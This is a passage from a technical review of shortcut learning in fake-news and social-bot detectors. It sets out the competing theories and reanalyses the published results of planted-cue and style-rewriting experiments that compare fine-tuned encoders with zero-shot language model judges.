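The same work includes an experiment on images of digits in which colour agreed with the label in 80% to 90% of the training items and 10% of the test items. Ordinary training gave 91.1% accuracy on the training data and 23.7% on the test data. This is weaker evidence for starvation than it appears, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The digit's shape could therefore predict at most 75% of them, so colour was the better predictor in the training data.

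A test on photographs of celebrities, in which blond men were rare, gives stronger evidence because the hair colour to be predicted is visible in the picture. Ordinary training reached 94.6% accuracy on average but only 40.4% on the worst group. With a penalty on large scores, designed to counter gradient starvation, the same kind of network reached 83.2% on the worst group. The network could therefore learn the right feature from those data, but ordinary training had prevented it.

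Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, offer a competing explanation to gradient starvation. They trace the problem to the solution that training eventually reaches, which classifies every training item by a safe margin with the smallest possible weights. This favours a large cue, because a cue ten times as large as the content signal needs only a tenth of the weight. In their simulation, the cue was right in 90% of the training items and the content in all of them, yet the linear model scored 100% in training and under 40% when the link between cue and label was reversed. It had fitted the exceptions to the cue by memorising random noise. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, found that the reliance can persist even when training controls the margins, so the margin explanation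 does not give the whole cause either.

Puli and colleagues restrict their analysis to tasks where the input determines the label, such as naming a visible hair colour. Much of misinformation detection doesn't meet this condition. A reader can't tell from the Eastmere item, for example, how the council voted. The cue then carries information about the label that the readable content lacks, and even a perfect learner would use it to minimise the training loss. Simplicity bias and starvation may increase a text detector's reliance on cues, but that reliance can arise without them.

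Where the text does determine the label, a few counterexamples can help a great deal. In *An Empirical Study on Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Pre-trained Language Models*, Tu, Lalwani and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned encoder models to decide whether one sentence follows from another. The shortcut in the training data was that pairs with many words in common usually had the answer "yes". On a challenge set of examples chosen so that this shortcut fails, BERT scored 62.5% and the largest RoBERTa 77.1%.

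When Tu and colleagues removed the training examples that most clearly contradicted the shortcut, most models fell to near chance. Removing the same number of random examples had no such effect. The counterexamples also took longer to learn, over 15 passes through the data, as expected if models learn the cue first. Fine-tuned text models can therefore avoid following the simplest feature, but they need training examples in which it fails.

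### What fine-tuning does to pretrained features

Fine-tuning could also do harm by damaging the encoder, which Kumar and colleagues call feature distortion. In an invented example, an encoder reduces two measurements, x₁ and x₂, to their sum, and the correct output is always twice that sum. In every training item, x₂ happens to be zero.

The frozen method only has to learn a head weight of 2 to be right for all inputs. Fine-tuning from a head weight of 0 changes the head and the encoder together. With very small steps, it ends with a head weight of about 1.25 and an encoder weight on x₁ of about 1.60. Their product is 2, so the model gets the training items right. But the encoder's weight on x₂ is still 1, because x₂ was zero throughout training. For a test item that has only x₂, the model therefore outputs about 1.25 × x₂ instead of the correct 2 × x₂.

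The theorem by Kumar and colleagues covers two-layer linear networks that predict a number, with good pretrained features and test data that vary in directions missing from the training data. Their experiments with deep networks, all on images, are broadly consistent with it. Freezing the pretrained features worked better than fine-tuning on eight of ten shifted test sets, and the two exceptions were designed to resemble the training data closely. Fine-tuning could also work better when the pretrained features were poorer.

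They checked the mechanism directly on one dataset of animal pictures. Fine-tuning moved the features of familiar types of animal by 0.0188 on average and those of unfamiliar types by 0.0167. This difference is in the predicted direction but small. Stronger support comes from the finding that training the head first and then fine-tuning the whole model moved the features far less than fine-tuning alone, and raised average accuracy on the shifted test sets from 59.3% to 68.9%.

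Distortion may partly explain why a fine-tuned BERT does badly on news about unfamiliar topics. It doesn't explain failure under a reversed cue well, because angry and calm texts both occur in training and only their pairing with the labels changes. It also can't explain why Wan and colleagues' BERT and DeBERTa detectors fell far below chance under reversed cues, because the detectors' encoders were frozen.

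A change in behaviour also does not prove that fine-tuning has erased an earlier ability. *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* (2023) trained models on artificial tasks and then fine-tuned them on data with a misleading correlation. When the fine-tuning used a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored performance on the original task. The models had kept the original ability, and fine-tuning had added a small mechanism that used the correlation.

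### Retraining only the last layer

If the useful features survive, a new head might be enough to recover them. In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained networks in the ordinary way, then replaced the head with one fitted on a small set of items in which the cue no longer predicted the label. They left the rest of the network unchanged. They measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and cue, such as water birds photographed on land, and reported the lowest.

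| Task and misleading cue | Worst group, original head | Worst group, new head | Average, original head | Average, new head |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird type | 74.9% | 92.9% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| Hair colour (gender) | 46.9% | 88.3% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| Relation between two sentences (negation words) | 65.9% | 74.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| Toxic comments (mentions of social groups) | 55.6% | 70.1% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

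The last two rows are the closest to misinformation detection because they are text tasks with a fine-tuned BERT. Their gains are smaller than the gain for hair colour but still substantial. In these cases, much of the problem was how the head weighted the features. Freezing the encoder therefore gives little protection by itself, since the head still learns from the labels.

The pictures also show that a network can represent a feature without using it. When every training picture of a bird had the matching background, accuracy on the worst group was 38.4%, but it rose to 94% when the researchers replaced the backgrounds with plain grey. Shah and colleagues had measured only what their networks used. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated one of Shah's set-ups, in which a simple digit is stacked on a picture of a car or truck. A new head could recover the vehicle with high accuracy when the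 digit matched the label in 99% of training items, but not when it matched in all of them.

The method needs a set of items balanced for the cue, so someone has to know what the cue is. In the worked example, retraining on balanced items would reduce the cue's weight to zero and leave the content's weight at 0.85, so the detector would score 70% whichever way the cue pointed. The method also can't add information that the encoder's vector lacks. If the vector contained nothing about whether the council voted to close the library, the new head would do no better than chance.

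## Experiments that plant a false cue in the training data

A planted-cue test links a cue to the label in the training data and reverses the link in the test data. Both sets come from the same collection, so the definition of "fake" stays the same. Wan and colleagues ran such tests on many datasets in TruthOverTricks (NeurIPS 2025). The claim that zero-shot judges resist shortcuts rests largely on their results.

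### Datasets and detectors

TruthOverTricks uses 16 datasets. Fourteen are existing collections of rumours, fake news and health misinformation, and the researchers made the other two by altering facts in correct answers to questions. The items range from single sentences of about 11 words to articles of about 1,100. The researchers took at most 1,000 items from each dataset, nearly always with equal numbers of real and fake items. They used 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing, so an ordinary test set has at most 200 items.

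Besides the two judges and the frozen BERT and DeBERTa detectors, the comparison includes three trained detectors with some protection against misleading features:

- CMTR works with summaries of the text, which may drop irrelevant wording.
- DisC represents a text as a graph and tries to separate the parts that determine the label from those that merely go with it.
- CATCH attempts a similar separation and comes from research on hate speech.

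### How rewriting plants a cue

In the main experiments, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 adds a cue by rewriting each item in two opposite ways, such as formally and informally. In training, the detector might see all the fake items in their formal version and all the real ones in their informal version. The false story about the Eastmere library would then read like a council notice, and a true story about a bus route would read like a text message. In the test set, the fake items are informal and the real ones are formal, so a detector that has learned to label formal text as fake will get every item wrong. The researchers then repeat the experiment with the two tones swapped and report the average of both pairings.

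The cues for sentiment (positive or negative), tone (formal or informal) and word choice (simple or complex) all work this way. In one false report, a shark on a Houston freeway is an "incredible" sight in the positive version and an "absolutely disgusting" one in the negative version. For the age and gender cues, the rewriting model was instructed to write as a young or an older person, or as a man or a woman.

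General rewriting does not specify a cue. Its three forms are a paraphrase, a more convincing version in a serious style, and an expansion into a news story. Each form leaves its own patterns of style and length, which a detector can learn to recognise. The three forms give six possible pairings, and the reported score is again an average.

The test works only if the rewriting adds the cue without changing the facts. Wan and colleagues asked three experts to pick, for example, the more formal of two versions, and measured their agreement with the intended answer using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance level. The average was 0.90 for tone and word choice, but every expert scored close to zero for age and gender, so the rewriting had not produced a recognisable cue for either of those.

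The experts also judged whether paired texts stated the same fact. In 100 pairs, one text was a rewrite of the other, and in another 100 the texts were unrelated. The experts were right 91.2% of the time on average, but this is weaker evidence that the rewrites kept the facts than it appears, because unrelated texts are easy to spot. If all the errors fell on the genuine pairs, the experts thought that about 18 of the 100 rewrites had changed the fact. The researchers also note that the convincing version sometimes contains invented details and the news story contains many. A true item with invented details is no longer entirely true, so a judge that rejects it may be right even though its answer is counted as an error.

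### The main results

The table shows average accuracy across the 16 datasets. The first row gives scores on the original texts after ordinary training. In the other rows, the five detectors were trained on data with the planted pairing, while the two judges had no training on the task.

| Test | Mistral | Llama 3 | BERT | DeBERTa | CMTR | DisC | CATCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original texts | 53.9% | 58.8% | 78.1% | 80.2% | 76.9% | 78.4% | 78.2% |
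| General rewriting | 52.6% | 54.8% | 17.3% | 11.2% | 22.9% | 14.9% | 16.9% |
| Sentiment | 51.9% | 52.6% | 9.1% | 19.2% | 10.7% | 8.9% | 17.0% |
| Tone | 54.3% | 56.4% | 8.8% | 6.7% | 10.8% | 9.0% | 14.9% |
| Word choice | 54.3% | 56.9% | 7.0% | 6.4% | 8.9% | 6.8% | 16.1% |
| Age | 54.5% | 53.8% | 73.4% | 74.6% | 73.6% | 73.7% | 73.1% |
| Gender | 53.0% | 53.6% | 74.3% | 74.0% | 73.6% | 74.8% | 74.6% |

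DeBERTa had the best score on the original texts and the worst when the planted cue was tone or word choice. The debiasing methods helped only a little. CATCH scored 15% to 17% under every kind of planted cue and CMTR scored 22.9% under general rewriting, but these are still far below the 50% expected from guessing. This is unsurprising because the planted cue fits every label in these training sets, so a method meant to separate meaningful features from misleading ones has no training item in which the cue fails.

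The rows for age and gender serve as an accidental control, because experts could see no cue in the rewritten texts. The trained detectors lost only 3 to 6 percentage points on these rows, so rewriting the texts and rearranging the data do little harm unless there is a cue to learn.

In relative terms, Llama 3 lost more accuracy in these two rows (8.5% and 8.9%) than any trained detector did. Most of its loss comes from a few datasets. Its accuracy fell from 66.5% to about 40% on COCO, a collection of tweets about COVID-19 conspiracy theories, and from 74.0% to about 52% on the vaccine tweets of AntiVax. One likely reason is that the rewriting model, when asked to write as a particular kind of person, often refused to rewrite misinformation and returned a refusal message instead. A judge that receives only this message can't assess the original false tweet, and may well label the refusal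 true. The same messages would help a trained detector, since they mark an item as fake in both the training and the test data.

### Why a score far below chance shows that the cue was learned

DeBERTa scored 6.4% on balanced data, so it must be relying on something that separates the two classes almost perfectly, because reversing every verdict would give 93.6% accuracy.

The design also identifies what that something is. In the reversed test, the planted cue points to the wrong label for every item, so each correct verdict goes against the cue and each wrong verdict agrees with it:

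share of verdicts that follow the cue = 1 − accuracy

DeBERTa thus followed the planted word choice on 93.6% of the test items. Averaging over both pairings strengthens this conclusion, because a detector that always linked complex words with fake news, whatever its training data, would do badly on one pairing and well on the other. Only a detector that learns whichever link is in its training data would do badly on both.

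Three further experiments with DeBERTa support this interpretation. In one, Wan and colleagues tracked training on the AntiVax tweets step by step. As the average training loss fell, accuracy on the reversed test set also fell, because the detector was getting better at using the cue.

Another experiment replaced a growing share of the AntiVax training items with items that had the same pairing as the test set. Accuracy rose with that share, whereas a detector that ignored the cue would have scored about the same throughout. When nearly all the training items matched the test set, accuracy approached 100%. DeBERTa had scored 93.0% on the original tweets, so the cue now helped it. Age and gender were again the exception.

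The most direct evidence comes from a sentiment classification test. The researchers gave detectors trained with planted sentiment two sets of texts unrelated to misinformation, each with 1,000 positive and 1,000 negative items. The detectors were up to 26.7% more accurate at telling positive from negative than before the training, although they had received no sentiment labels. The encoder was frozen, so its vectors must have contained the sentiment information from the start. Training changed only the small classifier, which learned to use sentiment to label texts "fake" or "real".

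The strength of the effect varied between datasets, and it was often weaker where the original labels were easy to predict. Under general rewriting, BERT's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 47.3% on one of the Kaggle sets, and from 58.5% to 1.7% on NQ-Misinfo, one of the two datasets of altered facts. Under planted sentiment, DeBERTa kept an accuracy of 74.2% on the same Kaggle set. The models evidently still relied partly on something else in those Kaggle articles, which could equally have been the content or another shortcut that survived the rewriting, such as topic. One exception to the pattern is FakeNewsAMT, where DeBERTa fell from 99.0% to 9.2% under general rewriting.

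The researchers acknowledge that these scores describe an extreme case. The planted cue matches the label in 100% of the training items, which real cues rarely do, so a detector can reach a low training loss from the cue alone, without using the content. The experiment therefore shows that trained detectors can learn these cues and will then follow them almost completely. It doesn't measure how much a detector trained on ordinary news depends on tone or word choice.

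### What the judges' scores can show

Several features of the experiment prevent it from supporting Wan and colleagues' view that the judges' stability is a sign of deeper understanding.

The most basic difference is that the judges never saw the planted pairing of cue and label. DeBERTa would also have been safe if its classifier had never received those training items. When the researchers trained and tested detectors on the rewritten texts without linking the cue to the label, the scores differed only slightly from the original ones. These conditions were closer to those the judges faced, though the detectors still had rewritten texts to learn from.

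The judges' scores also had little room to fall. Llama 3 started only 8.8 points above guessing, whereas DeBERTa could lose all of its 80.2 points because it could learn to give wrong answers.

The average across datasets also hides larger losses. On ten of the 16 datasets, Llama 3's accuracy on the original texts ranged from 30.5% to 66.5%, with an average of 49.0%. The other six, on which it scored above 70%, are RumourEval, Celebrity, FakeNewsAMT, PolitiFact, AntiVax and one of the Kaggle sets. Averaging the published scores separately for the two groups gives a different picture:

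| Llama 3's average accuracy | Original | General rewriting | Sentiment | Word choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six datasets above 70% | 75.2% | 61.4% | 57.3% | 67.6% |
| Other ten datasets | 49.0% | 50.8% | 49.8% | 50.4% |

On the six datasets where it scored best, Llama 3 lost 14 points under general rewriting and 18 under added sentiment. That is more than half of its lead over guessing (50%) in the first case and about 70% in the second. Choosing datasets by their high starting scores exaggerates the losses somewhat, since some of those scores will have been lucky, and altered facts may account for part of the rest. DeBERTa fell much further on the same six datasets, from 89.2% to 15.7% under general rewriting, but Llama 3 still lost too much when the style changed to be called robust.

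#### Why the average can't reveal a built-in preference

A zero-shot judge can still have a built-in preference. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024), a survey of how language models use shortcuts, separates "instinctive" shortcuts, which come from a model's training, from "acquired" ones, which come from examples in the prompt. A zero-shot prompt has no examples, so only instinctive shortcuts remain. The averaged scores in TruthOverTricks can't reveal these shortcuts.

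Let F be the share of fake items that a judge calls fake and R the share of real items that it calls fake, with a subscript for the tone: a for angry and c for calm. One test set has angry fake items and calm real ones, and the other has the reverse. With equal numbers of each label, the accuracies are

angry fakes, calm real items: (F_a + 1 − R_c) / 2

calm fakes, angry real items: (F_c + 1 − R_a) / 2

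average: 1/2 + (F_a + F_c − R_a − R_c) / 4

If a judge looks only at tone and calls every angry text fake, F_a and R_a are 100% and F_c and R_c are 0%. It scores 100% on one test set and 0% on the other, so its average is 50%, the same as a judge that flips a coin. Any preference that raises F_a and R_a by the same amount cancels out of the average.

The difference between the two accuracies does reveal the preference:

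difference: (F_a + R_a − F_c − R_c) / 2

The gap between the two scores is 100 points for a judge that looks only at tone and zero for one that ignores tone. The published tables contain only the averages. Llama 3's 56.4% under planted tone could therefore come from 56.4% on each pairing, or from 100% on one and 12.8% on the other. Nothing suggests that the gap is as large as in the second case, but the reported figures are compatible with anything in between. Publishing the two scores separately would show the gap without a new experiment.

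The judges' rows thus measure how well the judges assess rewritten texts when the cue is, on average, unrelated to the label, not whether they rely on the cue.

#### Which explanations survive

The BERT and DeBERTa encoders were frozen, so overwritten pretrained knowledge can't explain their results. It was enough for the small classifier to learn a cue, though overwriting may still matter for other detectors.

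Deeper understanding may explain the judges' stability, but the experiment does not test this. Testing it would require training a large language model on the same planted data as BERT and DeBERTa. If the model then ignored the cue, its size or pretraining would explain why. If it relied on the cue as BERT and DeBERTa did, that would mean the judges were stable because they had not been trained on the planted data.

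*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested a planted cue on a different task, fine-tuning the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 to rate the sentiment of reviews. Reviews that mentioned ambiance always had high ratings in the training data but lower ones in the test data. The model was less accurate than a copy fine-tuned without the misleading link, so Llama 3 can learn to rely on a planted cue during fine-tuning. However, tags in the reviews made the cue easier to notice, and rating a review is a much simpler task than checking a claim.

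### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% confident. Wan and colleagues sorted verdicts into ten groups by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

error = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

where n_b is the number of verdicts in group b and N the total. For the judges, they took the probability of the word "true" or "false" in the answer as the confidence.

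Planted cues made most trained detectors much worse calibrated, and their confidence rose as their accuracy fell. A moderation system that sends only low-confidence cases to a human reviewer would therefore miss these errors. The judges' calibration changed little. These results partly follow from the accuracy results, because calibration error depends on accuracy. A detector that is 95% confident and 6% accurate must have a calibration error of about 0.89. If a judge's accuracy and confidence do not change, the average gap between them must also stay the same. The judges' calibration may also be less stable under other kinds of rewriting. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) found that restyled articles damaged both the accuracy and the calibration of zero-shot judges, and warns against using a model's confidence to decide which restyled texts to trust.

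### Cues that were already in the datasets

TruthOverTricks also tests cues without rewriting the items. The researchers used automatic classifiers to sort the original items by sentiment, topic and style (subjective or neutral). They also sorted them by perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model, here GPT-2, predicts a text. They then chose training items in which the cue went with one label and test items in which it went with the other. As a control, they trained the same detector on a random selection of the same size.

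The table gives DeBERTa's accuracy averaged over the datasets. The sentiment row leaves out RumourEval, which had nine test items.

| Cue | Random training items | Misleading training items |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 81.3% | 57.4% |
| Style | 82.2% | 72.9% |
| Topic | 82.0% | 72.9% |
| Perplexity | 80.8% | 54.2% |

These drops are much smaller than those for added cues, and on some datasets the misleading selection improved the score. This is plausible because the cues in natural text are fainter and overlap with the content. Each cue has only one pairing, with no swapped version to average in, so the test could in principle show a judge's built-in preference, which the averaged scores can't. But the test sets are too small and too lopsided for this.

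Celebrity and COCO each have two test items for the style cue, and Twitter16 has eight for the sentiment cue. With two items, a detector can score only 0%, 50% or 100%, so DeBERTa's improvement from 50% to 100% on COCO reflects one more correct answer. The researchers also ran each trained detector five times and reported the best result. A detector guessing at random on two items would score 100% in at least one of five independent runs about 76% of the time. Reporting the best run matters less for the added cues, where the test sets are larger and the choice can only overstate the trained detectors' performance.

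A more serious problem is that the test sets seem to contain only fake items, although the paper describes them as having both classes. AntiVax has 239 negative fake items and 223 positive real ones, so 20% of both groups would be about 92 items. The reported sentiment test set has 51, which is close to 20% of the fake group alone. The other datasets show the same pattern, as do the test sets for style and topic. The scores are also consistent with test sets that contain only fake items. CMTR got 57% on the ordinary NQ-Misinfo test set, but when trained on random items it got 100% on the 92 items chosen for style. A detector that labels everything fake would also get 100% on a set with no real items.

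If this inference is right, accuracy on these sets is the share of fake items that a detector calls fake, and 50% has no special meaning. Mistral averaged about 33% for sentiment, 37% for topic and perplexity, and 30% for style. On Gossipcop, a collection of celebrity news, it scored between 2.5% and 9.5%, compared with 43.0% on the ordinary test set. Mistral had not been trained on any misleading pairing, so these low scores can't come from a planted cue. They suggest that Mistral calls most Gossipcop items true, which would lower its accuracy on any set of fake items, whatever their tone.

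The absence of real items also weakens the results for trained detectors. NQ-Misinfo contains only 42 subjective fake items and 458 neutral ones. If the test set holds neutral fakes, at most 42 of the 412 items for training and validation can be fake. DeBERTa's score on that test fell from 46.7% to 0%, the largest relative drop in its results. A detector that had learned only that fake items are rare, and nothing about style, would also score 0%. The random control doesn't rule out this explanation, since a random selection would have contained about as many fake items as real ones.

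The experiments with added cues don't have this problem because their test sets contain the same items as the ordinary test sets, with nearly equal numbers of real and fake items. These experiments are much better evidence that trained detectors learn cues.

### The same design applied to social bots

Zheng, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Bot Meets Shortcut*, used a similar design to study detectors of social bots, which are automated accounts that imitate people. These detectors decide from a user's posts whether the account is a bot. The label has nothing to do with truth, but a cue such as sentiment can mislead a detector in the same way. The researchers selected users whose posts already had a certain sentiment, emotion, topic or set of values, and did not rewrite the test posts. In training, for example, the bots might be cheerful and the humans angry. Accuracy fell by an average of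 32% in relative terms.

Their main text-based detector is a frozen RoBERTa with a small classifier, much like the BERT and DeBERTa detectors in TruthOverTricks. They tested it on a reversed set and on a balanced set where the cue had no link to the label. Its accuracy fell by an average of 50% on the reversed sets and 17% on the balanced ones, again in relative terms. A detector that used the links between accounts and one designed to reduce bias were also affected. The study did not include a zero-shot judge.

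The results for sentiment show how much the outcome depends on the dataset:

| Dataset | Reversed test, ordinary training | Reversed test, misleading training | Balanced test, misleading training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cresci-2015 | 94.5% | 56.5% | 78.0% |
| Cresci-2017 | 88.4% | 28.7% | 62.5% |
| Twibot-20 | 68.2% | 5.1% | 52.3% |

The less accurate the detector was after ordinary training, the more its accuracy fell. This also held for the other three cues, at least when comparing Twibot-20 with the two older datasets. It is what one would expect if greater reliance on the cue means less reliance on the genuine signs of a bot.

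Zheng and colleagues found the same overconfidence. In the example they plot, a detector given ordinary training had an expected calibration error of 0.06 on a balanced test, while one given misleading training had an error of 0.92 on a reversed test. The second detector gave 946 of its 1,000 verdicts with over 90% confidence.

The average score on the balanced test can hide reliance on a cue. If half of the test items follow the training pairing and half reverse it, overall accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two halves. On Twibot-20, a score of 52.3% overall and 5.1% on reversed items implies about 99.5% on the items where sentiment points to the right label. The detector was following sentiment almost every time, though its overall score looks barely better than guessing. Llama 3's averaged score under planted sentiment in TruthOverTricks was 52.6%.

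## Experiments that rewrite only the test articles

A rewriting test leaves the training data unchanged. Researchers train a detector on ordinary articles, or prompt a zero-shot judge, and compare its score on the original test articles with its score on restyled versions. A language model restyles the articles, usually making the fake ones sound more respectable and the real ones more sensational, so that style suggests the wrong label. The false Eastmere item might become "At its meeting on Monday, Eastmere council voted to close the town's only library", while a true report about a bus route would read like a tabloid story.

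Unlike a planted-cue test, a rewriting test measures how much a detector relies on style after ordinary training, because any link between style and label was already in the training articles. It can also reveal a judge's built-in preference, because it uses only one pairing of style and label, so the effects of the preference don't average out. On a balanced test set, an accuracy below 50% means the judge rejects real articles more often than fake ones.

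### Articles in the style of other publishers

Wu, Guo and Hooi (2024) introduced a style attack in *Fake News in Sheep's Clothing* that later studies have reused. They had GPT-3.5 rewrite fake test articles in the style of CNN and real ones in the style of the National Enquirer, an American tabloid. The test sets contain 90 political articles from PolitiFact, 1,584 celebrity articles from GossipCop and 1,500 articles from LUN, whose fake items are satire, hoaxes and propaganda. The table shows macro-F1 before and after the rewriting.

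| Model | PolitiFact | GossipCop | LUN |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.0% → 72.3% | 74.5% → 69.0% | 81.0% → 56.4% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 87.4% → 76.2% | 74.1% → 71.0% | 82.1% → 52.5% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 86.3% → 74.6% | 73.8% → 71.0% | 83.7% → 53.3% |
| GPT-3.5, zero-shot | 69.6% → 42.1% | 56.3% → 39.6% | 80.0% → 59.6% |
| InstructGPT, zero-shot | 64.6% → 43.9% | 50.4% → 41.3% | 68.2% → 56.8% |
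| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 63.2% → 33.2% | 53.5% → 25.8% | 71.0% → 32.6% |

On PolitiFact, the three trained detectors lost 11 to 13 points, while GPT-3.5 lost 27 and LLaMA2-13B lost 30. On GossipCop, the trained detectors lost 3 to 6 points, while GPT-3.5 lost 17 and LLaMA2-13B lost 28. LUN was the only dataset on which some judges lost less than the trained detectors. GPT-3.5 lost 20 points there and DeBERTa lost 30, although LLaMA2-13B lost 38.

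Some of the judges' scores are too low for confusion to explain. On a balanced test set, giving every article the same verdict yields a macro-F1 of 33.3%, and any lower score requires an accuracy below 50%. LLaMA2-13B scored 25.8% on GossipCop, so it got more verdicts wrong than right. It had no training on these datasets, so it must already have had a bias, unless the rewriting changed the facts in the articles.

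The trained detectors scored far higher on PolitiFact and GossipCop than the several detectors that scored below 10% in the planted-cue tests. After ordinary training, these detectors relied only partly on style. On LUN, however, all three fell close to the level of guessing. Wu and colleagues suggest that detectors trained on LUN learn the distinctive styles of satire, hoaxes and propaganda, which the rewriting removes.

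Other tests replaced CNN with The New York Times, and the National Enquirer with The Sun, a British tabloid. Replacing CNN hardly changed the results. GPT-3.5 scored 57% on PolitiFact with The Sun, compared with 42% with the National Enquirer. Only the real articles differ between these two tests, so the National Enquirer style must have led GPT-3.5 to reject many true stories. Adding two or four labelled examples to the prompt changed its scores on the restyled articles by less than four points.

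Newer judges had the same weakness. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* reports results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B on the same restyled articles. On the most damaging of the four versions, accuracy was between 31% and 41% for every model on every dataset. Llama 3's accuracy on LUN fell from 86.9% to 37.1%.

The study also used rewrites that gave real and fake articles the same tone. Objective and neutral versions barely lowered accuracy, while sensational and emotional versions reduced it to between 58% and 83% of its original value. An alarming tone may make every article look fake, or the models may handle such text badly in any task. The researchers did not test the second possibility. Poor handling of unfamiliar text could push accuracy towards 50%, but it doesn't readily explain scores well below that.

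### Positive, negative and neutral versions

Changing the articles' sentiment produced the opposite ranking. In *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth (2026) had a language model rewrite the PolitiFact and GossipCop test sets to make the real articles negative and the fake ones positive. They chose this direction because earlier research had linked real news with positive sentiment and fake news with negative.

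On PolitiFact, RoBERTa's macro-F1 fell by 21.5 points, from 81.3% to 59.8%. Of the two zero-shot judges, Llama 3.1 lost 4.9 points from 72.7%, and Qwen 2.5 lost 5.2 points from 58.4%. On GossipCop, RoBERTa lost 16.1 points and the two judges lost 4.0 and 5.5. Taken alone, these results support the claim that zero-shot judges resist surface cues.

The individual verdicts give a different picture. Tahmasebi and colleagues also made positive, negative and neutral versions of every test article and counted how often Llama 3.1 changed its answer. Such a change is a prediction flip, for example when the judge accepts a real article in its original form but rejects the negative version. From their counts, one can work out the share of articles that Llama 3.1 called fake:

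| Version | PolitiFact, real | PolitiFact, fake | GossipCop, real | GossipCop, fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 49% | 20% | 34% |
| Positive | 27% | 56% | 51% | 55% |
| Negative | 29% | 67% | 54% | 64% |
| Neutral | 11% | 36% | 20% | 25% |

Emotion of either kind made Llama 3.1 more likely to answer "fake", whether the article was real or fake. In the GossipCop attack, it wrongly labeled many more real articles fake, but it also caught more fakes. Going by the flip counts, Llama 3.1 changed its verdict on 549 of the 1,584 articles, about a third, but its macro-F1 fell by only four points because the two effects largely offset each other.

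The attack contrasted positive with negative text, whereas Llama 3.1 mainly distinguished emotional from neutral text. Based on the same counts, pairing negative real articles with neutral fakes would have reduced accuracy on GossipCop from 57% on the originals to about 35% (the average of the 46% of real articles accepted and the 25% of fakes caught), and on PolitiFact from 74% to 53%. The small losses in the published comparison are therefore poor evidence that the judge ignored tone.

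When every article was neutral, the judges missed most of the fakes. Llama 3.1 caught 36% of them on PolitiFact and 25% on GossipCop, while Qwen 2.5 caught 22% and under 4%. Trained detectors can fail in the same way. A fine-tuned DeBERTa caught 40% of the neutral fakes on PolitiFact, though it caught 87% on GossipCop.

Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that detectors tend to label neutral articles real and emotional ones fake. For Llama 3.1, the comparison between neutral and emotional versions clearly supports this, but the comparison between neutral versions and originals gives weaker support. On PolitiFact, the judge labeled almost as many neutral versions fake (21 of 90) as originals (22 of 90). The neutral wording mainly made real and fake articles harder to tell apart. The judge missed ten fakes that it had detected in their original wording, detected four that it had missed, and labeled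 five real articles fake that it had previously labeled real.

Qwen 2.5's figure of under 4% also needs a baseline. In *MANTIS*, the same model's accuracy and macro-F1 on the original GossipCop articles imply that it recognised only about 11% of one class, presumably the fakes, so it was already labelling nearly every article real before the tone was neutralised.

### Tests aimed at the judges' preference

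The English tests in *MANTIS* rewrite articles in the direction that should be hardest for a judge, going by the flip counts. GPT-5-mini rewrote the articles in three separate ways. For writing style, it gave the fakes a mainstream news style and the real articles a tabloid style. For emotion, it made the fakes neutral and the real articles more emotional. For framing, it presented the fakes as useful public information and the real articles as attempts to get attention and shares. The table shows macro-F1 on PolitiFact for the three trained detectors and four of the seven judges.

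| Model | Original | Writing style | Emotion | Framing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | 86.6% | 81.4% | 85.5% | 84.2% |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 89.8% | 81.5% | 89.9% | 80.8% |
| DeBERTa, fine-tuned | 88.9% | 85.2% | 90.1% | 80.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 70.9% | 52.2% | 56.4% | 54.0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B, zero-shot | 72.7% | 54.2% | 60.0% | 54.2% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, zero-shot | 79.5% | 59.1% | 66.5% | 53.4% |
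| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, zero-shot | 80.4% | 60.9% | 58.4% | 56.8% |

The trained detectors lost at most 9 points. The seven zero-shot language model judges lost between 7 and 26 points, and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a 2026 model, lost about 20 or more under each change.

The emotion column is the closest match to the sentiment attack by Tahmasebi and colleagues. Both studies tested RoBERTa and Llama-3.1-8B on the same split of PolitiFact and asked Llama almost the same question. RoBERTa lost 21.5 points when real articles became negative and fakes positive, but nothing when real articles became emotional and fakes neutral. Llama 3.1 lost 4.9 points in the first case and 14.6 in the second. The studies also differ in their rewriting methods and in RoBERTa's initial score, but the direction of the rewriting is the most likely reason for the reversal, since the flip counts predict a large loss for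 Llama 3.1 in the second case. RoBERTa may have learned a link between positive or negative sentiment and the label from its training articles, but neither study tested this.

Accuracy and macro-F1 together also show how a judge's errors divide between the classes. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash judged all 45 PolitiFact articles of one class correctly both before and after the change of writing style. In the other class, its correct verdicts fell from 28 to 14. The second class is probably the fakes, because Llama 3.1 recognised every real article in this test set and missed many of the fakes. If so, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash missed more fakes when they were rewritten in a mainstream style, but still recognised every real article rewritten in a tabloid style.

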